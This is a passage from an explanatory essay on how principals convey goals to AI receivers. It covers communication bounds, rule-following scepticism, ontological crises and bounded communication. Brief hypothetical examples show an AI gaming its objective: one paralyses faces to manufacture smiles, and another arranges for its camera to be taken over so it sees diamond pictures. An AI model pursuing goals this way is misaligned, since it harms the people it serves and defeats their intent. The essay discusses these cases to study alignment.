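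A sender may need more bits than the receiver's uncertainty suggests, as an example in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (Haramaty and Sudan, 2012) shows. Alice wants to tell Bob her favourite film. Each has ranked the same list of films, and they know that no film's place differs by more than two between their rankings. Alice's favourite must therefore be one of Bob's top three, so he needs only about 1.6 bits of information to identify it. But Alice doesn't know which three they are. If the list has a million films, she can ignore the rankings and name the film using 20 bits. With a shared random dictionary, a small fixed number of bits is enough however long the list is. Without one, Haramaty and Sudan's methods need messages that grow very slowly with the length of the list, and they left open whether any method could avoid this growth.

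Alice and Bob could also compare rankings first and agree on one, and then a very short message would be enough. Haramaty and Sudan dismiss this as wasteful for a single message. Agreeing on a ranking first makes more sense for a principal who will give the same receiver many goals.

### The shortest description

It is hard to give probabilities to goals that nobody has listed in advance. Another approach is to ask for the length of the shortest description of a goal, in a language precise enough for a computer to act on. The answer depends on the language. If A and B are two such languages and both are universal, meaning that each can express any computation, then for every goal g

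$$|L_A(g) - L_B(g)| \le c$$

where L is the length of the shortest description and c is a constant that doesn't depend on g. This is the invariance theorem. It holds because anyone who has a description in B can turn it into one in A by putting a translator in front, a program that lets A's computer run descriptions written in B. The same works in the other direction, so c need be no longer than the longer of the two translators.

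When a goal's description is enormously long, c hardly matters, and the length depends almost entirely on the goal. But the goals that principals send have shorter descriptions, so the choice of language can matter. If the translator takes a million bits, the theorem allows the same goal to take 50 bits in one language and 900,000 in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann's results required a reasonable programming language for the same reason.

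A translator can be as large as a language model. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that achieves a given score on it. They then measure how short a program can be if it can use a trained model. They count the program and any data inside it, but not Python, its libraries or the model. They compress examples and prompts using the model's predictions, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits.

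The starting models had learned only to predict text. On school maths problems, none scored above 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, the size of about 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. An untrained copy of a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, never scored above 1.1% with any program tested, while the trained version reached 67.6%.

One can think of a computer with Olmo3-32B installed as having its own description language. An ordinary computer could use the same 4,358-bit program, but someone would first have to send it the model. At 16 bits for each of its 32 billion weights, the model takes up 512 billion bits, more than 100 million times the length of the program. A translator shorter than the model may exist, but no algorithm can find the shortest one in general. The lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report are upper limits for the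 same reason.

Further training can shorten the message again. Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score before this training, but afterwards making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. The training included data for these same maths problems, which may explain part of the improvement.

These figures combine the information needed to specify a task with the information needed to learn how to do it, which the rest of the problem keeps apart. A program that gets a model to solve maths problems may supply either, and its length in bits doesn't show which. The figures do show that a few hundred characters can specify a complicated task to a receiver that already has most of what it needs.

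### Agreement without a common prior

Messages can also go back and forth. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before their judgements agree. There are N agents and M tasks. Each task has D possible states of the world and an objective f, which gives every state a value between 0 and 1. Each agent starts with its own prior over the states, and the agents take turns announcing the value they expect. Every surprising announcement lets at least one agent rule out some states. They finish when, for each task and each pair of agents, the probability that their expected values differ by no more than ε is greater than 1 − δ.

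In the main results, the agents are honest, perfectly rational and able to compute anything instantly. Nayebi reasons that if agreement is hard for them to reach, it will be harder for real people and machines.

Say the value of a booking depends on 30 yes-or-no facts about the venue and the guests. There are then 2<sup>30</sup> states, or just over a billion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had shown that two agents who share a prior can agree after a number of messages of order 1/(δε<sup>2</sup>), a result that Nayebi reported in the first version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025). For agents with different priors, the current version gives an upper bound of order

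$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

which for two agents and one task is of order D + 1/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>). The table compares these with Nayebi's lower bounds. It leaves out all constants, including the factors for the number of tasks and agents, so the figures are only rough guides to size.

| Situation | Bound | Value at ε = δ = 0.1 and D = 2<sup>30</sup> |
|---|---|---|
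| Common prior: always enough | 1/(δε<sup>2</sup>) messages | 1,000 |
| No common prior: always enough | D + 1/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>) messages | about 1.07 billion |
| No common prior: hardest cases need at least this, by any method | log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits | about 3 |
| No common prior: hardest cases need at least this, by one class of methods | Dν + log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits | about 107 million, if ν = 0.1 |

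Without a common prior, the upper bound is about a million times higher, and nearly all of the increase comes from D. The agents must build a common prior before they can use Aaronson's method. While they still disagree, one of them will soon hear something unexpected and rule out at least one state. In the worst case, they rule out the states almost one at a time.

A billion messages would be enough for any two agents, but they may need fewer. The lower bound that holds for every method is of order MN<sup>2</sup> log(1/ε) bits and does not depend on the number of states, D. D appears only in a bound for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit can change the odds by no more than a fixed factor and the agents build their common prior in a particular way. That bound also includes ν, which measures how far apart the priors are at the start. Nayebi's general result therefore does not rule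 out one principal and one receiver agreeing on one task with few bits.

The number of bits needed grows with the number of objectives. Nayebi concludes that nobody can efficiently align a system with all human values, and recommends choosing a small set that people can agree on. With a separate objective for each of the 2<sup>30</sup> states, two agents would need around 14 billion bits, again ignoring constants. That is far too many for a conversation, but it is less than two gigabytes, and developers train language models on terabytes. Thirty facts may also be too few. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi said the number of states is usually "exponentially large in practice".

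The requirements are higher for agents that can't compute everything and must learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If their priors differ only over a rare event, they may draw many samples before it appears. Nayebi proves that when the priors are a distance ν apart, some cases need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. For a difference of one in a million, that is about a million samples. Nayebi recommends concentrating checks on the most dangerous situations instead of spreading them evenly.

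### How agreement differs from delegation

In Nayebi's framework, the agents share an objective from the start. Any of them could work out the value of any state, and they disagree only about which state they are in, so they reach agreement by pooling what they know about the world. The venue organiser has a different problem because the agent doesn't yet have her objective.

Agreement is also symmetrical, so it can succeed when the agent's messages persuade the organiser to expect what the agent expects, whereas delegation requires the agent to adopt her goal. A receiver can also adopt a goal without agreeing about its prospects. A caterer may think the organiser's menu will be unpopular and still cook it exactly as she wants. Finally, two agents who agree on the expected value of one plan may still disagree about which of several plans is best. Nayebi addresses this last problem by letting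 f record which action is best, so that agreeing on f means agreeing on what to do.

The framework would be closer to delegation if each "state" were a possible goal of the principal's and f gave the value of an action under that goal. But she knows her own goal, or at least knows it better than anyone else, and nobody has such an advantage in the hard cases in Nayebi's proofs. If both sides number the possible goals in the same way and the receiver believes her, she can identify one goal out of 2<sup>30</sup> by sending 30 bits. A receiver with coarser categories than hers couldn't use the same numbering, so even this simple solution depends on the receiver.

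The worst case may also be a poor guide because real goals have structure. An arbitrary objective over 30 yes-or-no facts needs a separate value for each of about a billion combinations. If each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, 30 numbers are enough, which takes 300 bits at 10 bits each. Most people's wishes are not quite that simple. Step-free access, for example, matters much more if a guest uses a wheelchair. But a few extra numbers can cover a few such exceptions. Nayebi also holds that alignment is feasible if people limit the objectives and use the structure of tasks. The 300 bits are enough, though, only if the receiver already knows to add the numbers together and which fact each one is about.

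## The case that every instruction depends on how it is read

If the organiser began her 300-bit message by telling the receiver to add the numbers together, the receiver would have to know what "add" means, and any explanation would use other words it had to understand. Some philosophers have concluded that no message can contain everything needed to understand it. This problem affects even instructions as complete as "add 2", unlike the problem of incomplete contracts, which have gaps because nobody thought of the hurricane or the vase.

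### A pupil who adds 2

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to continue series of numbers. The teacher has tested him up to 1000. When she asks him to keep adding 2 from there, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, and he replies that he went on in the same way. He has understood her order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Going over the old examples won't help, because they fit his reading as well as hers.

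The teacher may insist that she meant him to write 1002, but she probably wasn't thinking of that number when she gave the order, and she can't have thought of every later step. She could tell him to always write the next number but one, but then he has to apply "next but one" at every step, and he may do that in his own way too.

Wittgenstein compares a rule to a signpost. Travellers go the way its finger points, but they didn't learn to do that from the post. Someone could paint an arrow on the post to explain which way to read it, but travellers would then need to know how to read the arrow.

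The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument in a 1982 book, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out step by step. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

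$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions, and infinitely many others, since the sceptic could replace 57 with any larger number and 5 with any other answer. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 if "plus" means addition. The dispute is about what makes it true that she meant addition.

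She might reply that she learned a general method, not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts all the marbles. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting for every heap she has dealt with so far, and 5 for this one. The same doubt applies to any further rule she gives for applying the first.

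Armstrong and Mindermann allow an observer to know everything a person would do. Kripke's sceptic allows more, including all her thoughts, feelings and mental images, and still finds nothing that shows she means addition by "plus". The argument works for any word. If the organiser has only ever held events for fewer than 57 people, her past bookings can't rule out that by "quiet" she means quiet for events of that size and next to a motorway for larger ones. The argument ultimately implies that nobody means anything by any word, which Kripke himself calls "insane and intolerable".

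### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) had raised a similar doubt about translation. A linguist is studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "rabbit". As EBSCO's *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, she can test her guess by saying "Gavagai" when the next rabbit appears and seeing whether the speaker agrees. But her results will also fit other translations. "Gavagai" might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit. These are present whenever a rabbit is, so the speaker will agree in exactly the same situations.

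The linguist might try asking, "Is this the same rabbit as that?", but she first has to translate the question. The encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman* points out that her translation might mean "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" The speaker would give the same answer to both questions. An odd translation of one phrase makes up for an odd translation of another, so neither error shows. Quine concludes that translation is indeterminate. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) presents the argument that the choice between rival schemes hardly affects which sentences come out true, so there can be no fact about which scheme is correct.

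Critics can object that Quine counts only public behaviour as evidence, and that a speaker knows what she means. Kripke's sceptic doesn't depend on that restriction. But for someone passing on a goal, Quine's rival translations are much less of a threat than quus. Anyone who asks for a gavagai will get a rabbit under all three translations, with zero regret, because nobody can hand over a stage of a rabbit, or an attached ear, without handing over the rabbit. The receiver would go wrong only if it changed the meaning of one word without changing the others to match, and so counted ears and feet when someone asked how many gavagais were in the field. A receiver that read "plus" as quus would act differently as soon as it met a large enough number.

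### Moral rules for machines

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply Wittgenstein's argument to machines that follow moral rules. Their Interpretation Problem is that any rule or goal has an unlimited number of readings, including valid ones that its author would reject. In an example they take from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine told to make people happy infers that happy people smile and paralyses everyone's face into a grin. Its designers could define happiness more carefully, but the machine would have to interpret that definition too.

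A useful example comes from American football. Players invented the "flying wedge", in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. It broke no rule and was very effective, but it was also dangerous and dull to watch, so the sport banned it. The rules had never mentioned skill or flair, and people may not have noticed how much they valued these qualities until the wedge threatened them. Tax law develops similarly, with accountants looking for new loopholes as legislators close old ones.

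But the players who formed the wedge hadn't misread anything. They knew what a touchdown was and found a new way to score one. That makes the wedge more like the broken vase, a case the rule-writers hadn't foreseen. Badea and Artus treat both misreadings and unforeseen cases as problems of interpretation, although adding a rule, which stopped the wedge, would never satisfy Kripke's sceptic.

They also propose a "Law of Interpretative Exposure": the more a machine can affect the world, the more its users are exposed to the Interpretation Problem. A chess program can't do much harm, however strangely it interprets its goal. They call the relation proportional but offer no way to measure either side, so the law is better taken as a sensible warning. They suggest that designers should give a machine only as much power as its reasoning can handle.

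Since more rules won't solve the problem, Badea and Artus want machines to interpret rules in the light of values. A machine would have explicit values, such as honesty, and would rank them above its practical goals. The values would be vague on purpose, because there are many ways to be honest and the machine should be free to find them. People would convey these values by a method called "Show, not Tell", in which they examine the machine's behaviour and its justifications, then adjust it. Badea and Artus particularly favour "relational" values such as being trusted, because a machine may have no way to measure honesty but can find out whether a particular person trusts it.

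The obvious objection is that values need interpreting too. Badea and Artus accept this for an instruction like "always interpret the rules of the game artistically", and a finite number of demonstrations of honesty will fit some strange values as well as the right one. Trust also has a practical weakness, because a machine can win it by flattery or deception. Still, Badea and Artus's proposal has the advantage that people keep judging and adjusting the machine, much as Kripke thought people do with one another.

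### Practice and correction

Kripke's own answer, his "sceptical solution", accepts that no fact about a person makes it true that she means addition. Other people are still entitled to say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes look like ordinary ones. A grocer handed a slip reading "five red apples" counts out five red apples. If he started giving bizarre quantities, people would stop treating him as someone who understood "five". If we consider a person entirely on his own, whatever seems right to him is right, and the idea that a rule guides him has no content. Kripke still allows that a man alone on an island since birth can follow rules, because other people can judge his answers by their own community's standards.

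The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community is finite too. Everything its members have said or will ever say fits both addition and some function that differs from addition for numbers too large for any of them to handle. And if whatever seems right to the islander is right for him, the same seems true of the community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a more basic objection, due mainly to Paul Boghossian. Kripke's solution relies on norms about when to say that someone means addition. If there are no facts about what any rule requires, there are also no facts about whether people have complied with those norms.

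Wittgenstein's own answer was probably different. He wrote that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". He used "interpretation" only for replacing one statement of a rule with another, which can go on forever. People who have learned to use signposts follow them correctly without interpreting them, as a result of training and an established custom of using signposts. An explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, so whether a particular signpost leaves any doubt is an empirical question. John McDowell and others think this removes the paradox, because the paradox depends on the mistaken idea that understanding always involves interpreting. Critics reply that this still doesn't explain what makes one way of following a rule the correct one.

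A principal wants the receiver to apply an instruction as she would. Training and correction can bring this about even if no one can explain what makes a given application correct, so she can often leave that question to philosophers.

### Dispositions

Another reply is that to mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum. The woman would have answered 125 if someone had asked her earlier, so she meant plus and not quus.

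Kripke raises three objections to the theory that a person's dispositions determine what she means by "plus". Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. If she always forgets to carry, she will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and the theory implies that she has correctly computed some other function. Finally, a description of what she would answer leaves out what she should answer, which the meaning of "plus" determines.

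Blackburn defended the theory against the first objection by arguing that a person might have dispositions she never gets to show, just as a glass is fragile even in places it will never reach, such as the star system Alpha Centauri. Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, whereas a person who could handle every number might need a brain the size of the universe.

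The finiteness of dispositions hardly matters to someone delegating a task. If two readings of "quiet" differ only for events with more guests than there are atoms, she won't regret the choice of the wrong one. Mistakes are a much bigger problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's wishes from her errors. A receiver that copied her dispositions faithfully would copy her errors too.

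### Charity and natural kinds of thing

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, held that interpreting a speaker requires charity, which means assuming that she is mostly right about the world and mostly makes sense. The linguist has to assume that people who say "Gavagai" near rabbits have noticed the rabbits. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), prefers a more careful version, in which interpreters give a person the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived her life, including false beliefs if others have deceived her.

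Lewis explained why fitting the organiser's behaviour isn't enough 35 years before Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar result. A person could see and do exactly the same things in two possible worlds, even if everything she never sees is horrible in one of them. An interpretation gives each world a probability and a value. If the interpreter swaps these figures between the two worlds, the interpretation fits her behaviour just as well. So the organiser's bookings are compatible with a strong wish for her guests to suffer wherever she won't find out. The principle of charity rules this out, because it isn't a reasonable thing to want.

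Charity can make people seem more reasonable, by the interpreter's standards, than they are. A charitable agent could misread the buyer who wants to drive out her neighbours. Davidson also argued that thought and language need at least two people who respond to each other and to a world they share. The philosopher Claudine Verheggen has developed this argument, but she takes it to show that nobody can explain meaning in more basic terms. If she is right, we can't use the argument as a recipe for building a receiver that understands.

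Lewis adds that charity works only if some properties are more natural than others. Being green is more natural than being "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Addition is more natural than quaddition (the operation that "quus" stands for), because quaddition has an extra "or" in its definition. Addition is therefore the default, and a person who intends to quadd must say or think something that counts in favour of it. In the same way, an interpreter should assume that a person wants a long life, rather than a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants one that lasts an even number of weeks.

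The receiver's prior would depend partly on how natural a goal is, so natural goals would be easier to convey than contrived ones. That seems roughly right for "add 2", though many real rules have arbitrary thresholds. The pupil's series, with its larger steps after 1000 and 2000, looks rather like a table of income tax bands. Naturalness alone also can't always identify the goal. Liking noise is as natural as liking quiet, so the receiver still needs charity, or some other knowledge of people, to decide which the organiser prefers.

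Philosophers have raised other difficulties for Lewis. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from which function is most natural. The second objection is weaker when applied to a receiver, which has to infer what someone else means.

### Quus and language models

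Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, use Kripke's argument to criticise the way researchers test language models. A model learns from a finite amount of text, and researchers test it on a finite number of problems. Even if those problems are unlike anything in its training, a perfect score is compatible with countless rules that would give different answers later. They argue that shared practice helps less here than it does with people, because other speakers can keep correcting a person, while a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements.

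They therefore tested whether models could state a rule and apply it to new cases. They used 214 pairs of school maths problems. The problems in each pair had the same structure but different stories and numbers. A model wrote a formula for one problem, then used it to solve the other. Two Qwen3 models did almost equally well when solving the second problem directly, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their formulas, the larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%.

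The larger model's score fell to 43.5% when the researchers extended the range of the numbers. It had found the right formula for 191 of the problems, and it solved 181 of these with the original numbers but only 90 with the extended range. In another test, the researchers gave it a step-by-step rule for addition. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but carried out the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90.

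Barman and colleagues conclude that models haven't fully learned to form rules and extend them. But these results don't show that the models learned something like quus. A model that writes the correct formula and then gets the arithmetic wrong probably has the right rule and can't carry it out reliably, like a person multiplying long numbers in her head. The researchers also acknowledge that tools might improve the results, and the models they name, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, are well behind today's best.

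Their tests are finite too. A model that added 35-digit numbers perfectly might still be following a rule that changes at 36 digits, so Kripke's argument gives no reason to prefer their tests to the benchmarks they criticise. A better reason to prefer the tests is that they check the steps as well as the answer. A principal who cares how the receiver does a job would want to know that most of those correct sums came from some other method.

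### People have the same problem

Kripke's argument applies to human receivers as well as machines. The grocer's past uses of "five" fit infinitely many rules, yet his customers still get five apples. Because the argument applies equally to instructions that succeed and instructions that fail, it can't explain why some fail. It does show that the words alone don't determine what the receiver will do. The pupil who wrote 1004 had the same lessons as pupils who write 1002, so his error is a receiver-dependent loss.

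More detail can help even though the receiver has to interpret it. The teacher only needs to rule out the readings this pupil might adopt, and "keep adding 2 after 1000 as well" may be enough. People seldom need even that, because they have similar bodies and upbringings and have spent years correcting one another. Machines have a different history, though language models have learned from an enormous record of how people use words. Research on natural latents, a mathematical account of when different minds should form the same concepts, addresses how much people and machines are likely to share. Experiments can also measure how often readers of a written rule disagree.

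The most troublesome receiver would agree with its principal in every case so far and differ in the next. The teacher found out how her pupil had read the instruction only when he wrote 1004, which was harmless and easy to correct. An agent running an electricity grid might cause a blackout before anyone discovered how it had understood its instructions.

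## What is lost when sender and receiver divide the world differently

The pupil who wrote 1004 worked with the same numbers as his teacher, but a receiver may have no category for something the principal cares about, or may have categories she has never needed. The agent that classifies venues only by whether they have music puts a silent library and a room beside a motorway in the same class. If the organiser rates the library 10 and the room 3, and the agent in effect tosses a coin between them, then no matter how well it understands English, its expected regret is 3.5.

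Suppose another agent has sound recordings from every room. It can tell a room with a steady hum from one where people can hear speech through the wall, but the organiser has never compared the two. Because the agent makes finer distinctions than her goal contains, it must decide how to treat such cases itself. A receiver that makes coarser distinctions would instead merge things she wants kept apart.

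### A goal written for an old model

A receiver can come to divide the world more finely after it has taken on a goal, because it learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal may no longer mean anything in its new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

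His proposed remedy is to translate. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model. A map φ takes each state s′ of the new model to a set of probabilities over the old states s. The agent can then value a new state by averaging the old utilities:

$$(U \circ \phi)(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\,U(s)$$

To find φ, de Blanc looks for two maps, one from each model to the other, that let either model be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also give matching predictions of the agent's sensor readings. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

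De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the last one. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The search settled on different maps from different starting points, and the φ in the table comes from the best of 10 runs. The last column adds the goal of standing in the third cell, which he doesn't consider.

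| New cell | Old cell, according to φ | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives well, since the agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to new cell 4. That is correct if the principal chose the third cell because it was one step from a door at the right-hand end. But if she chose it because it was two steps from a heater at the left-hand end, the agent should stand in new cell 3, and its regret is 1. Both reasons pick out the same cell in a four-cell corridor, so she could state her goal there without specifying which one she meant. The map's result matches the door reason only because of how the two corridors fit together, which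 has nothing to do with doors or heaters.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and only if the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it becomes impractical to compute for large models. The general problem remains open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still asks how an agent should update its beliefs when the definition of the world's states may change.

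A better search for φ would not remove the need for judgement. Suppose the organiser values a quiet room at 8, and the agent discovers that half of the rooms she calls quiet have a hum and the other half let speech through. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, argue that the value a rational person gives an option should equal the average value she expects to give its parts after thinking about them. This doesn't settle the value of each kind of room, since 8 and 8, 10 and 6, and 14 and 2 all average 8. If φ counts both kinds as quiet, U∘φ gives each of them 8, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

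In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange that both want. Each sees dividing it as a pure loss until they distinguish between its parts. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing it suits both. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, a person can expect to gain by drawing such distinctions before she acts. An agent that knew only the arborist's earlier goal, "a share of the orange", might have brought back the rind instead of the seeds.

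### What counts as a diamond

Even a precisely stated goal may not avoid this problem. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses the example of a goal to make as much diamond as possible. It defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, which looks exact.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the agent's model, a carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it. The programmers tell the agent to maximise the number of type-6 objects bound to four other type-6 objects. This goal is completely specified within that model, but real carbon atoms have parts, and an accurate model of the world might contain no type-6 objects at all.

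An agent that can consider only worlds of indivisible atoms must still explain the evidence for nuclei. Arbital suggests that its simplest explanation would be a gigantic computer, built of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the computer. It would behave exactly as if it valued only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, and not the diamonds in our world.

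A more sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and points out that it raises questions of value. Carbon-14 also has six protons and forms the same bonds, but it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. Suppose the agent can make a diamond of 100 ordinary carbon atoms or one of 150 carbon-14 atoms, and φ treats a carbon-14 atom as "carbon" with probability w. The diamonds are worth 100 and 150w, so the agent makes the carbon-14 diamond if w is more than 2/3.

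The old goal doesn't specify a value for w, and old examples can't supply one because natural diamonds contain practically no carbon-14. The right value depends on why the principal wanted diamonds. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of it decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, which might matter for a jewel meant to last forever but hardly at all for a drill bit.

Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People formed the category "person" by dealing with whole human minds, and then learned that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. Someone could know every relevant fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee. Anyone who designed a map from brain parts to "person" would be making that decision, even if they didn't notice.

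For this reason, Arbital recommends that an agent ask its programmers about ambiguous cases instead of averaging over the possible answers the way U∘φ does. But the agent also has to find its programmers in the new model, and it won't be able to if its instructions describe them as made of indivisible atoms and the new model has none.

A commenter on the article objects that the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, because nobody would really build an agent by writing its goal into a fixed picture of physics. A realistic agent would learn what "diamond" or "programmer" means from experience, and could relearn it the same way when its model of physics changed. The commenter adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection. The objection seems right about programmers, since people still recognised their friends after physicists discovered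 the nucleus. But it doesn't settle the value of w, because a learner that has seen only ordinary carbon has no examples to learn that value from.

### Finding the principal's concept in the receiver's model

According to Arbital, a real agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and switch to it, long before it discovers new physics. The programmers might then know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the agent's model. Today's AI systems already present this difficulty, because they learn their models of the world in training and no engineer designs them.

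*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that wants to cure a patient and has two treatments, with a hidden fact determining which one works. An observer who knows what the agent wants can learn about its beliefs from its choice. A theorem by Richens and Everitt, presented in the same work, generalises this idea. If an agent keeps its regret low however someone alters the mechanisms around it, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that matters to its utility. But the observer has to know that utility, and the theorem describes the world in variables fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how to match categories that the agent has made up for itself.

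Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* reduces the task to getting an AI to bring a real strawberry rather than a plastic one. It sets aside whether the AI might rob someone to get it and philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is. In the discussion below the article, a concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, and a goal concept picks out the states that the agent tries to bring about. Communicating a goal then means conveying such a concept to an agent that will act on it, so this account assumes the agent will adopt the goal.

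The obvious way to convey a goal about strawberries is to hold some up to the AI's camera, but the AI might conclude that the goal is a certain kind of picture rather than the strawberries themselves. De Blanc mentions that a designer could avoid ontological crises by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors receive, because those signals stay the same when the agent's model changes. He rejects the idea because designers care about the world, and the signals only stand in for it. Arbital gives the example of an agent whose goal is to see pictures of diamonds, and which arranges for something to take over its camera and show it some.

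### A receiver with too little memory

A coarser receiver can't hold all the distinctions the principal makes, even though she knows what she wants. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, calculates how much a sender must say to make up for this. In his model, two agents follow the same sequence of observations, and each has a fixed number of memory states. Two histories belong to the same class for an agent if every strategy that fits in its memory would give the same odds for what comes next. The agent with more memory can run all the other's strategies, so it draws every distinction the other draws, and each class of the smaller agent consists of one or more whole classes of the larger one.

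His simplest illustration has a sender with five classes and a receiver with two. Suppose one agent listens to the street outside the venue and distinguishes roadworks, traffic, a wedding next door, light rain and silence. A second agent controls the windows and distinguishes only "loud", which covers the first three, from "not loud". If the sender can send one bit at each step, it has two possible messages, so at least two of the three loud cases must share a message, and the receiver will treat them alike. Two bits allow four messages, which is enough to give each loud case its own.

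In general, R bits allow 2<sup>R</sup> different messages, so they can't resolve a merged class with more than 2<sup>R</sup> members, whatever code the agents use. If all classes come up equally often, Nixon's critical rate is

$$R_{\text{crit}} = \log_2 |Q_A| - \log_2 |Q_B|$$

where |Q<sub>A</sub>| and |Q<sub>B</sub>| are the numbers of classes for sender and receiver. For five and two it is 1.32 bits per step, which Nixon rounds up to 2.

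The main experiment uses a small simulated world with five states in a row and unreliable observations. A sender with 16 memory states has 781 classes and a receiver with one memory state has 289, so the critical rate is log<sub>2</sub>(781/289), or about 1.43 bits per step. The measured gap between the agents' intentions fell sharply near that rate, but reducing it to 0.1 required a much higher rate. In one set of tests it took 10 bits per step, which is enough to name any of the 781 classes outright.

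The receiver's classes contain 2.7 of the sender's on average, but the largest contain 43, and a fixed-length message would need 6 bits to identify one of those 43. But the agents seldom encounter most of the classes. Given how often each one comes up, Nixon calculates that 0.29 bits per step would be enough when the agents act at random, and 0.08 when they act nearly optimally. To reach such low rates, the sender must save up many steps and encode them together, so the receiver has to wait. Nixon proves that this works exactly only if each step's class is independent of the others.

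### What Nixon proves

The firmest result is that some loss is unavoidable when the receiver has a merged class with more than 2<sup>R</sup> members and that class keeps occurring. The theorem states that the loss is at least c, the smallest difference in intention between any two histories that the receiver merges and the sender doesn't. The proof supports only a smaller bound, c multiplied by the chance of confusion. For example, if the street is loud 60% of the time and the three kinds of noise are equally common, the window agent with one bit confuses them at least 0.6 × 1/3 = 20% of the time, so the minimum loss is 0.2c.

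"Intention" here covers the sender's beliefs, its choice of action and the value it expects. A window agent that can't tell roadworks from a wedding may therefore count as having lost something, even if it should close the windows in both cases and its regret is zero. Nixon acknowledges that many distinctions may not affect value and that the rate an agent needs could be much lower. Finding out which distinctions matter is an open problem.

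The theorem also assumes that both agents form their classes from the same sequence of observations, or that the receiver's observations are a degraded copy of the sender's. Delegation often meets neither condition. The organiser knows her guests and the booking agent knows the venues, so neither one's knowledge is a degraded copy of the other's. Nixon leaves such cases open.

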